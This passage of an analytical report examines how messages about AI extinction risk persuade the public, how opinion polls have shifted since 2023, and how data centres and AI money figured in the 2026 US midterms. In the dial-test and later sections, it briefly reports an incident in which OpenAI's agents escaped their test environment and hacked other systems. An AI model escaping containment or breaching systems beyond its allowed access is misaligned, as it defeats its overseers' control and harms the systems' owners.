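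The researchers suggest three psychological reasons why messages about extinction did poorly: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth adds up, and find it hard to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that nobody has directly tested these explanations for AI. Avoiding reminders of death also fits their results poorly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, though both are about mass death. An attack with such weapons may be easier to imagine.

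The ranking also doesn't prove that people are unconcerned. In the polls Trippenbach and colleagues cite, about 60% of people worry about losing control of AI. In their own five-country survey, 57% worry about its effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. If these worries are about equally common, the problem for campaigners may be that people don't know what they could do about extinction. One of the parliamentarians ControlAI briefed asked what they could do about it.

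The question participants answered did not specify what the petition would demand. Someone moved by a message about jobs might sign a petition for unemployment benefits and have no opinion on AGI. The ranking may help a campaign that wants people to care about AI policy, but it doesn't show which message would win the most support for a halt.

### When a real incident replaced a warning

In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial to show their moment-to-moment reactions. Engagious held two rounds, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The firm had expected that a script would need to begin with familiar problems, such as jobs and harm to children, to gain credibility before introducing catastrophic risks.

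In the first round, in July 2026, this worked less well than Engagious had hoped. The script argued that people should fear a catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of one. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

By the second round, in August, the full extent of the attack on Hugging Face was known. Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with a simple account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment and hacked other systems. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reported that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that talk of catastrophic risks no longer seemed like fearmongering.

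This supports the idea that people need an example before they believe in an unfamiliar danger. Trippenbach and colleagues use a similar idea to explain why *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, influenced the public even though its subject was mass death. Viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many had lived through the Second World War. People asked to imagine an AI takeover had no such memories, but Engagious' participants could compare it with a real event, the Hugging Face attack.

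The dial tests are weak evidence about how large the effect was. Engagious gives no scores or group sizes in its summary. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, adding an admission that the risks sounded like Hollywood and replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the more popular claim that it is dehumanising. The improvement could have come partly from those changes or from differences between the participants. Engagious also didn't test the same material in another order, so it can't show that starting with present harms is better than starting with extinction.

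Even in the first round, participants supported all six policies in the script whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government tests of AI systems, mandatory reporting of dangerous incidents and an emergency "kill switch". Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that officials would enforce them competently. If people support safety rules without believing in catastrophic risk, a campaign for such rules may not need to mention extinction. A campaign for a halt probably does, because it asks people to give up far more.

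### Who gives the warning, and what it says about China

Engagious' second round replaced the first round's prediction with an event, which would probably have been more persuasive whoever described it. The first round might suggest that chief executives are poor messengers, at least for conservatives, but the second did not test the same warning with a different speaker.

Some experimental evidence suggests that the speaker matters little. In an online experiment about AI's effects on the environment, a negative message increased support for regulation and a positive one reduced it, but it made almost no difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist. People may react differently when the speaker builds the technology he is warning about. They could take his warning as an admission of danger or as advertising. To find out, researchers would need to give several groups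 the same extinction warning, attributing it to an AI company's chief executive in one group, an employee who had resigned in another, and a scientist with no connection to the company in a third.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which messages about a scientific consensus increased support for AI intended to benefit society. A claim that scientists agree about the danger might likewise reduce support for AGI, but a campaigner would have to word it carefully because AI researchers disagree widely about the size of the risk.

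None of these experiments randomly varied whether the message mentioned China, and the dial tests offer only a hint of the effect. Conservatives worried more than liberals that China would obtain advanced chips and use them against the United States, and some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked. Most of those men still supported a binding international agreement. Mentioning China might therefore turn some people against a halt by the United States alone and towards one that includes both countries, a shift that polls offering only "pause" and "continue" would not detect.

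### From a higher risk to "don't build it"

A warning can increase opposition to AGI by making people think the risk is higher, after which some of them decide that nobody should build it. Most of the experiments measure only how risky people think AGI is, as Kestin and Soares's did at Harvard, or measure support for a milder policy.

We can roughly estimate how much a few headlines could raise support for a ban. If the standard deviation of answers on Hoes and Gilardi's five-point scale is 1.2, which is plausible for such a scale, an increase of 0.25 points is about 0.2 standard deviations. In the Sentience Institute's survey, people whose perceived risk was one standard deviation higher had support for bans 0.59 standard deviations higher. If perceived risk causes all of that difference, the headlines would raise support for a ban by about 0.12 standard deviations, which would take support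 from, for example, 30% to about 34%.

The true effect of the headlines could easily be smaller, because perceived risk probably doesn't cause the whole difference. A message could have a larger effect if it were longer, if it were repeated, or if it explained why building AGI carefully might not be enough.

Researchers could measure this directly by randomly assigning people to read a warning about extinction, a warning about jobs or an unrelated article. They could then ask everyone to estimate the risk and give their view of the ban on smarter-than-human AGI in the survey by Bullock and colleagues. To limit acquiescence bias, they should also ask people to choose between a ban, a conditional pause and regulation.

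The researchers would need about 540 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.17 standard deviations. They should also ask participants again after a month. If half of the effect had faded by then, they would need about 2,200 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting what remained. Most of the existing experiments used fewer people, but the organisations that already poll people about AI could easily afford an online survey of this size.

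### Choosing a message for its effect

Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners build support by talking about everyday harms, then use that support to pass rules that also reduce the risk of extinction. A law passed after a chatbot contributes to a suicide could require safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for developers, all of which would also apply to more dangerous systems. They compare this strategy to environmentalism, which joined separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy into a single cause.

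Campaigners can honestly focus on everyday harms if they care about those harms and say what else they want. People often support the same law for different reasons. But a campaigner who aims to stop AGI and talks only about children because that message tests well is hiding something supporters would want to know. Many people object to AGI because nobody asked for their consent, and recruiting them to a cause without telling them its purpose treats them in much the same way.

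It may also fail, because a parent who signs a petition about chatbots has not agreed to a halt and might be satisfied with an age limit. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that campaigns could stall at parental controls or symbolic bans.

Vivid stories raise a harder problem. The paper explains that people judge how common something is by how easily they can think of an example, so news of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot can make such deaths seem more frequent than they are. The authors then recommend such stories "regardless of how common they may be". A campaign that follows this advice gains some of its support from people who overestimate how common these deaths are. It could correct this mistake and still tell the story by also saying how rare such cases are, or that nobody knows.

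Describing the Hugging Face attack needs similar care. The attack is relevant to whether people could control AGI, but it isn't evidence that extinction is likely. A script that lets horrified listeners assume it is would be misleading, even if every sentence were true.

Every description of AI leaves something out, so campaigners and companies can't avoid framing, but they can ask whether their supporters would still agree after hearing what was omitted. Bingaman and colleagues gave one group both the sentence about progress and the one about danger. That group's average score was 2.55, close to the 2.50 of people who had read neither, which suggests that opinions created by a single sentence may not last once people hear the other side. The same test applies to AI companies when they promote AGI's benefits. Engagious also tried a script in favour of rapid AI progress, and participants did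 not believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy.

Talking openly about extinction may hurt a campaign less than the message rankings suggest, since a third of the lawmakers ControlAI briefed signed a statement that used the word "extinction". But those lawmakers could ask questions before signing, and a stranger who sees a single sentence online may well react differently.

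## Has opinion shifted as warnings reached the news, and does it affect votes?

Americans have become more negative about AI since late 2024, but the best-documented part of that change came before the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation. Fear of extinction was no more common in mid-2025 than in spring 2023. In the midterm elections of November 2026, voters backed limits on data centres almost everywhere these were on the ballot, yet in one post-election poll only 1% said AI had driven their vote.

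### Fear of extinction since 2023

To measure a change in opinion, pollsters have to ask the same question repeatedly, and Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on AI is rare. YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". The table shows their answers alongside the main warnings and incidents.

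| Date | Warning or incident | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | – |
| April 2023 | – | 46% |
| May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google; extinction statement | – |
| November 2023 | – | About 43% |
| May 2024 | Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever leave OpenAI | – |
| November–December 2024 | – | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| June 2025 | – | 43% |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | – |
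| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic | – |
| July 2026 | Attack on Hugging Face; AI employees' letter on pacing | – |
| September 2026 | Coxon leaves Anthropic | – |

The April 2023 figure comes from a YouGov poll of 20,810 adults. Concern seems to have fallen slightly by November, when YouGov (2023) asked again, and it was ten points lower by the end of 2024, according to MarketingProfs. During that period, the heads of the leading AI companies signed the extinction statement and two prominent safety researchers left OpenAI. Concern fell despite these warnings, though they may have slowed the decline.

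YouGov (2025) then found a six-point rise between March and June 2025, with no obvious warning to explain it. If each poll had a margin of error of about 4 points, the margin for the difference was about 5.7, so the rise barely exceeded that margin. The series also ends before the warnings of 2026. In a 2026 YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, but that could include nuclear weapons or an engineered virus, so the result can't be added to the series.

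The evidence of a warning's effect is better in Britain. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports that the share of Britons who named AI as a top threat to human survival rose suddenly in 2023, after six years of tracking, around the time of the extinction statement. But millions of people had also just discovered ChatGPT. Ipsos (2026), which tracks attitudes in 32 countries, attributes a sudden shift in opinion between 2022 and 2023 to ChatGPT and finds little change since.

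### A more negative view of AI in general

Pollsters have repeated questions about AI in general more recently. In *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), Gallup asks whether AI does more harm than good, and Quinnipiac (2026) asks the same about people's daily lives. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI* (2026) compares worry about the growing use of AI with the level in a 2023 poll. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports on two surveys of largely the same people.

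| Opinion | Pollster | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| AI's effects on society will be negative | YouGov | 34% (December 2024), 47% (June 2025) |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life | Quinnipiac | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026) |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | Quinnipiac | 56% (April 2025), 70% (March 2026) |
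| Worried about increased use of AI | Reuters | 68% (2023), 73% (June 2026) |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 42% (February–March 2026), 39% (June–July 2026) |
| Opposed to new data centres nearby | Annenberg Public Policy Center | 49% (February–March 2026), 61% (June–July 2026) |

Whether opinion appears to have shifted depends on the starting year. Gallup's figure rose eight points in a year, but only back to its 2023 level. Among people aged 18 to 29, however, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

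The 11-point rise in the share expecting more harm than good in Quinnipiac's polls came mostly from people making up their minds. The share with no opinion fell by seven points, while the share expecting more good than harm fell by four. YouGov (2026) found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026 in how many Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so views didn't worsen steadily.

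The YouGov and Quinnipiac increases were complete by March 2026, so neither the Hugging Face attack nor Coxon can have caused them. Annenberg's second survey ended on 19 July, before the full extent of the attack was known. Its design is the strongest of these because the same 1,241 people answered both times, so a change in who took part can't explain the results. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points in four months, while expectations of AI's overall impact did not change significantly. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental impact also grew over the year to September.

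Determining whether Coxon changed opinion would require polls that asked the same question shortly before and after his posts. A Reuters/Ipsos poll asked a suitable question in May 2023 and found that 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation, according to Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023).

### Why Coxon's posts spread

Coxon's posts passed 100 million views within days. Leike's resignation post of May 2024 had 6.1 million, and Sharma's warning that "the world is in peril" reached about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had been giving similar warnings since 2023. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes Coxon as a low-level employee, so seniority can't explain the difference in views.

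Leike and Coxon made different complaints, though Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's. Leike criticized how OpenAI was run, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", while Coxon told readers that the companies were gambling with their lives. That difference could account for some of the extra attention.

Coxon's colleagues Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks also confirmed his account, as did the Anthropic safety researcher Joe Benton, who called it "broadly accurate". They were responding to posts that were already spreading, but their confirmation made it hard to dismiss Coxon as one disgruntled employee.

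Coxon also had a recent example, the attack on Hugging Face, whereas Leike had nothing like it in 2024. Engagious' listeners had already seemed more receptive to talk of catastrophe after hearing about the attack.

Lichtenberg gives most weight to anger over data centres. Organised opposition to them barely existed when Leike resigned. Several trackers, including Gallup's, showed public opinion turning against data centres in February and March 2026, just as Sharma was leaving Anthropic. By September, according to Lichtenberg, 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. People who already resented the industry may have been more willing to believe the worst about it.

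The evidence for this explanation is mainly timing. The Annenberg results count somewhat against it, because opposition to data centres rose that spring and summer without making people more pessimistic about AI's overall impact. The explanation also can't account for the attention abroad, where readers presumably weren't concerned about data centres in Ohio.

It may also have been partly luck. Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call it an "availability cascade" when a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more of them repeat it and others hear it more often. In a related process, the information cascade, people see that many others have endorsed a claim and stop relying on their own judgement. Something trivial can start either one, such as which accounts happen to share a post in its first hour.

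Cascades can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so Coxon's 100 million views and Sharma's 1 million are not evidence of whether either was right. A cascade can also make agreement look wider than it is. Lichtenberg himself overestimates agreement when he treats Coxon's view count as over 100 million accounts "telling us that the window is open" for talk of extinction.

A single viral post isn't enough evidence to choose between these explanations, and both could be true. Anger at the industry would make a cascade easier to start, and confirmation from colleagues would help keep it going.

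The effect on politicians is easier to see. Within two days Senator Ted Cruz, a prominent advocate of beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said guardrails were needed. Senator Chris Murphy accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first", and Representative Ted Lieu renewed his campaign for an AI kill switch. In the UK, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Politicians risk little by making such statements, though. The guardrails Cruz wanted are also much milder than the ban on superintelligence that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had already planned to introduce.

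### Few people rank AI among their top issues

People can worry about something and still vote on other issues. Political scientists call the weight voters give an issue its salience. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026 and found that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that a quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't rank AI in their top two.

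That leaves about 2% who did both, or about 7% of the people who thought extinction likely. Among everyone else, between 5% and 6% put AI in their top two. Expecting extinction made almost no difference to how important people considered AI as a political issue.

Saying that respondents don't care is still too harsh. They could choose only two issues, so someone worried about rent and medical bills had no choice left for AI. Others may have called extinction "likely" without fully meaning it, since the answer didn't commit them to anything. The poll also came before the summer's incidents and Coxon's posts, and more voters may have ranked AI highly after those.

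Jain thinks AI will stay a low priority while the danger remains theoretical, but he thinks public opinion could change fast once people feel its effects. He compares it to abortion, where polls did not show how much ending *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. His poll gives this prediction a little support. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

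To vote based on AI, people also need to trust one party more than the other on the issue. About four in ten Americans in AP-NORC's September poll trusted neither party on AI, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally, according to the Los Angeles Times. President Trump refused to slow AI down, and 67% disapproved of his handling of AI, but only about half of Democrats thought their own party was better equipped to deal with it.

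### Local votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts 40 results in favour of limits. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 that would have supported construction. In the remaining vote, Harwood, North Dakota, turned down a new review requirement.

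Ohio had more of these measures than any other state, and some passed by large margins. In Trenton, 80% of voters approved a ban on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, and in Perry, 87% approved restrictions. WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) reports that people were worried about electricity bills, noise, pollution, water and official secrecy. One campaign group is now collecting signatures for a statewide ban on large data centres.

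These votes are only weak evidence of opposition to AGI, because people oppose data centres for many reasons. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 Americans, 65% of whom opposed data centres in their communities. When people gave reasons in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Another 13% broadly distrusted AI or the industry.

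This distrust may be more widespread than those answers suggest, since people often give the most respectable or immediate reason. In focus groups run by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, participants described data centres as "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". When he explained that data centres supported services such as Netflix, some replied that those services already worked fine. CBS News' exit poll found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good opposed having a data centre nearby, while those who expected it to help society were more open to one.

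The measures will not stop anyone from training a frontier model soon. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that many apply only to projects above a certain size or for a limited time, and that state law often protects projects with existing approvals. WVXU expects most Ohio projects that already have permits or are under construction to continue. Ohio's bans were local, although Talking Points Memo refers to "the outright ban on data center construction in Ohio". A company that can't build in one town can usually try the next, though it will have fewer places to go if more towns pass similar measures.

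### What decided the midterms

Democrats won power in Congress, and several of their winning candidates had campaigned against data centres. Two of the most prominent were Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor of Texas.

Two polls appear to disagree about how much AI mattered. Buchanan said in a webinar that his firm, Cygnal, found AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, 2026). But *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026) reported that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters.

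Both can be right, because a voter can have several major factors but only one main reason, and for most people that reason was something else. Drawing on its exit poll, CBS News (2026) describes the election as largely a rejection of Trump's policies by people unhappy with the economy. Data centres were part of that complaint because many voters blamed them for higher electricity bills.

The August survey offers the most direct evidence of a benefit to Democrats. Among people who opposed data centres, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. The link between opposing data centres and planning to vote Democratic remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

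It still doesn't prove that data centres changed votes. Someone angry about the cost of living might oppose a data centre and vote against the party in power for the same reason. Others may have chosen a Democrat first and then adopted the candidate's view of data centres. In the CBS exit poll, most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted mainly for Republicans, so opposition often didn't change a vote.

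Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, had both welcomed data centres and then moved to restrict them in the summer of 2026. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Two races prove little, but the results fit a national swing towards Democrats at least as well as they fit people voting on the issue of data centres. Researchers could learn more by comparing the swing in towns where a company had proposed a data centre with the swing in similar towns without a proposal.

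Public opinion on AI can still have political consequences, even though the issue ranks low. In the Cygnal poll, people named AI companies and data centres, along with health insurers and drug companies, as industries Democrats should crack down on. Regulating AI is unlikely to lose a politician many votes, though it may not win many either.

### Campaign money

AI companies and investors spent heavily on both sides of the argument over regulation. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) compares two funding groups. Public First, which shares its name with the polling firm, favours stricter rules and received money from Anthropic and Dario Amodei. Leading the Future favours light federal regulation, and its donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

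| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 17 | 48 |
| Elected | 10 | 41, with two races undecided |

The win rates, 59% and at least 85%, are weak evidence of which group had more influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Close races are more informative. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. But much of the backing money came from the cryptocurrency industry, and Democrats were winning in unexpected places anyway, so the losses don't show that voters were punishing candidates for taking AI money.

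The groups clashed most directly in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote the state's AI law. Public First spent $15 million supporting him, but he lost. But Leading the Future also lost a planned $25 million donation, which Brockman withdrew after protests from OpenAI employees. He had already given the group $25 million that year.

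Campaign spending did not always win a politician's agreement, either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, but he later supported state AI rules that the group's donors opposed.

Neither group campaigned to stop AGI, so even the most expensive contests over AI offered voters a choice between stricter and looser regulation. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia did raise extinction in his victory speech, saying that "tech titans build bunkers" while warning that their own creation could wipe out humanity. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reported that Casar called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". But Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. The ban that Casar and Sanders want would also need 60 votes, and would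 then go to a president who opposes even a slowdown.
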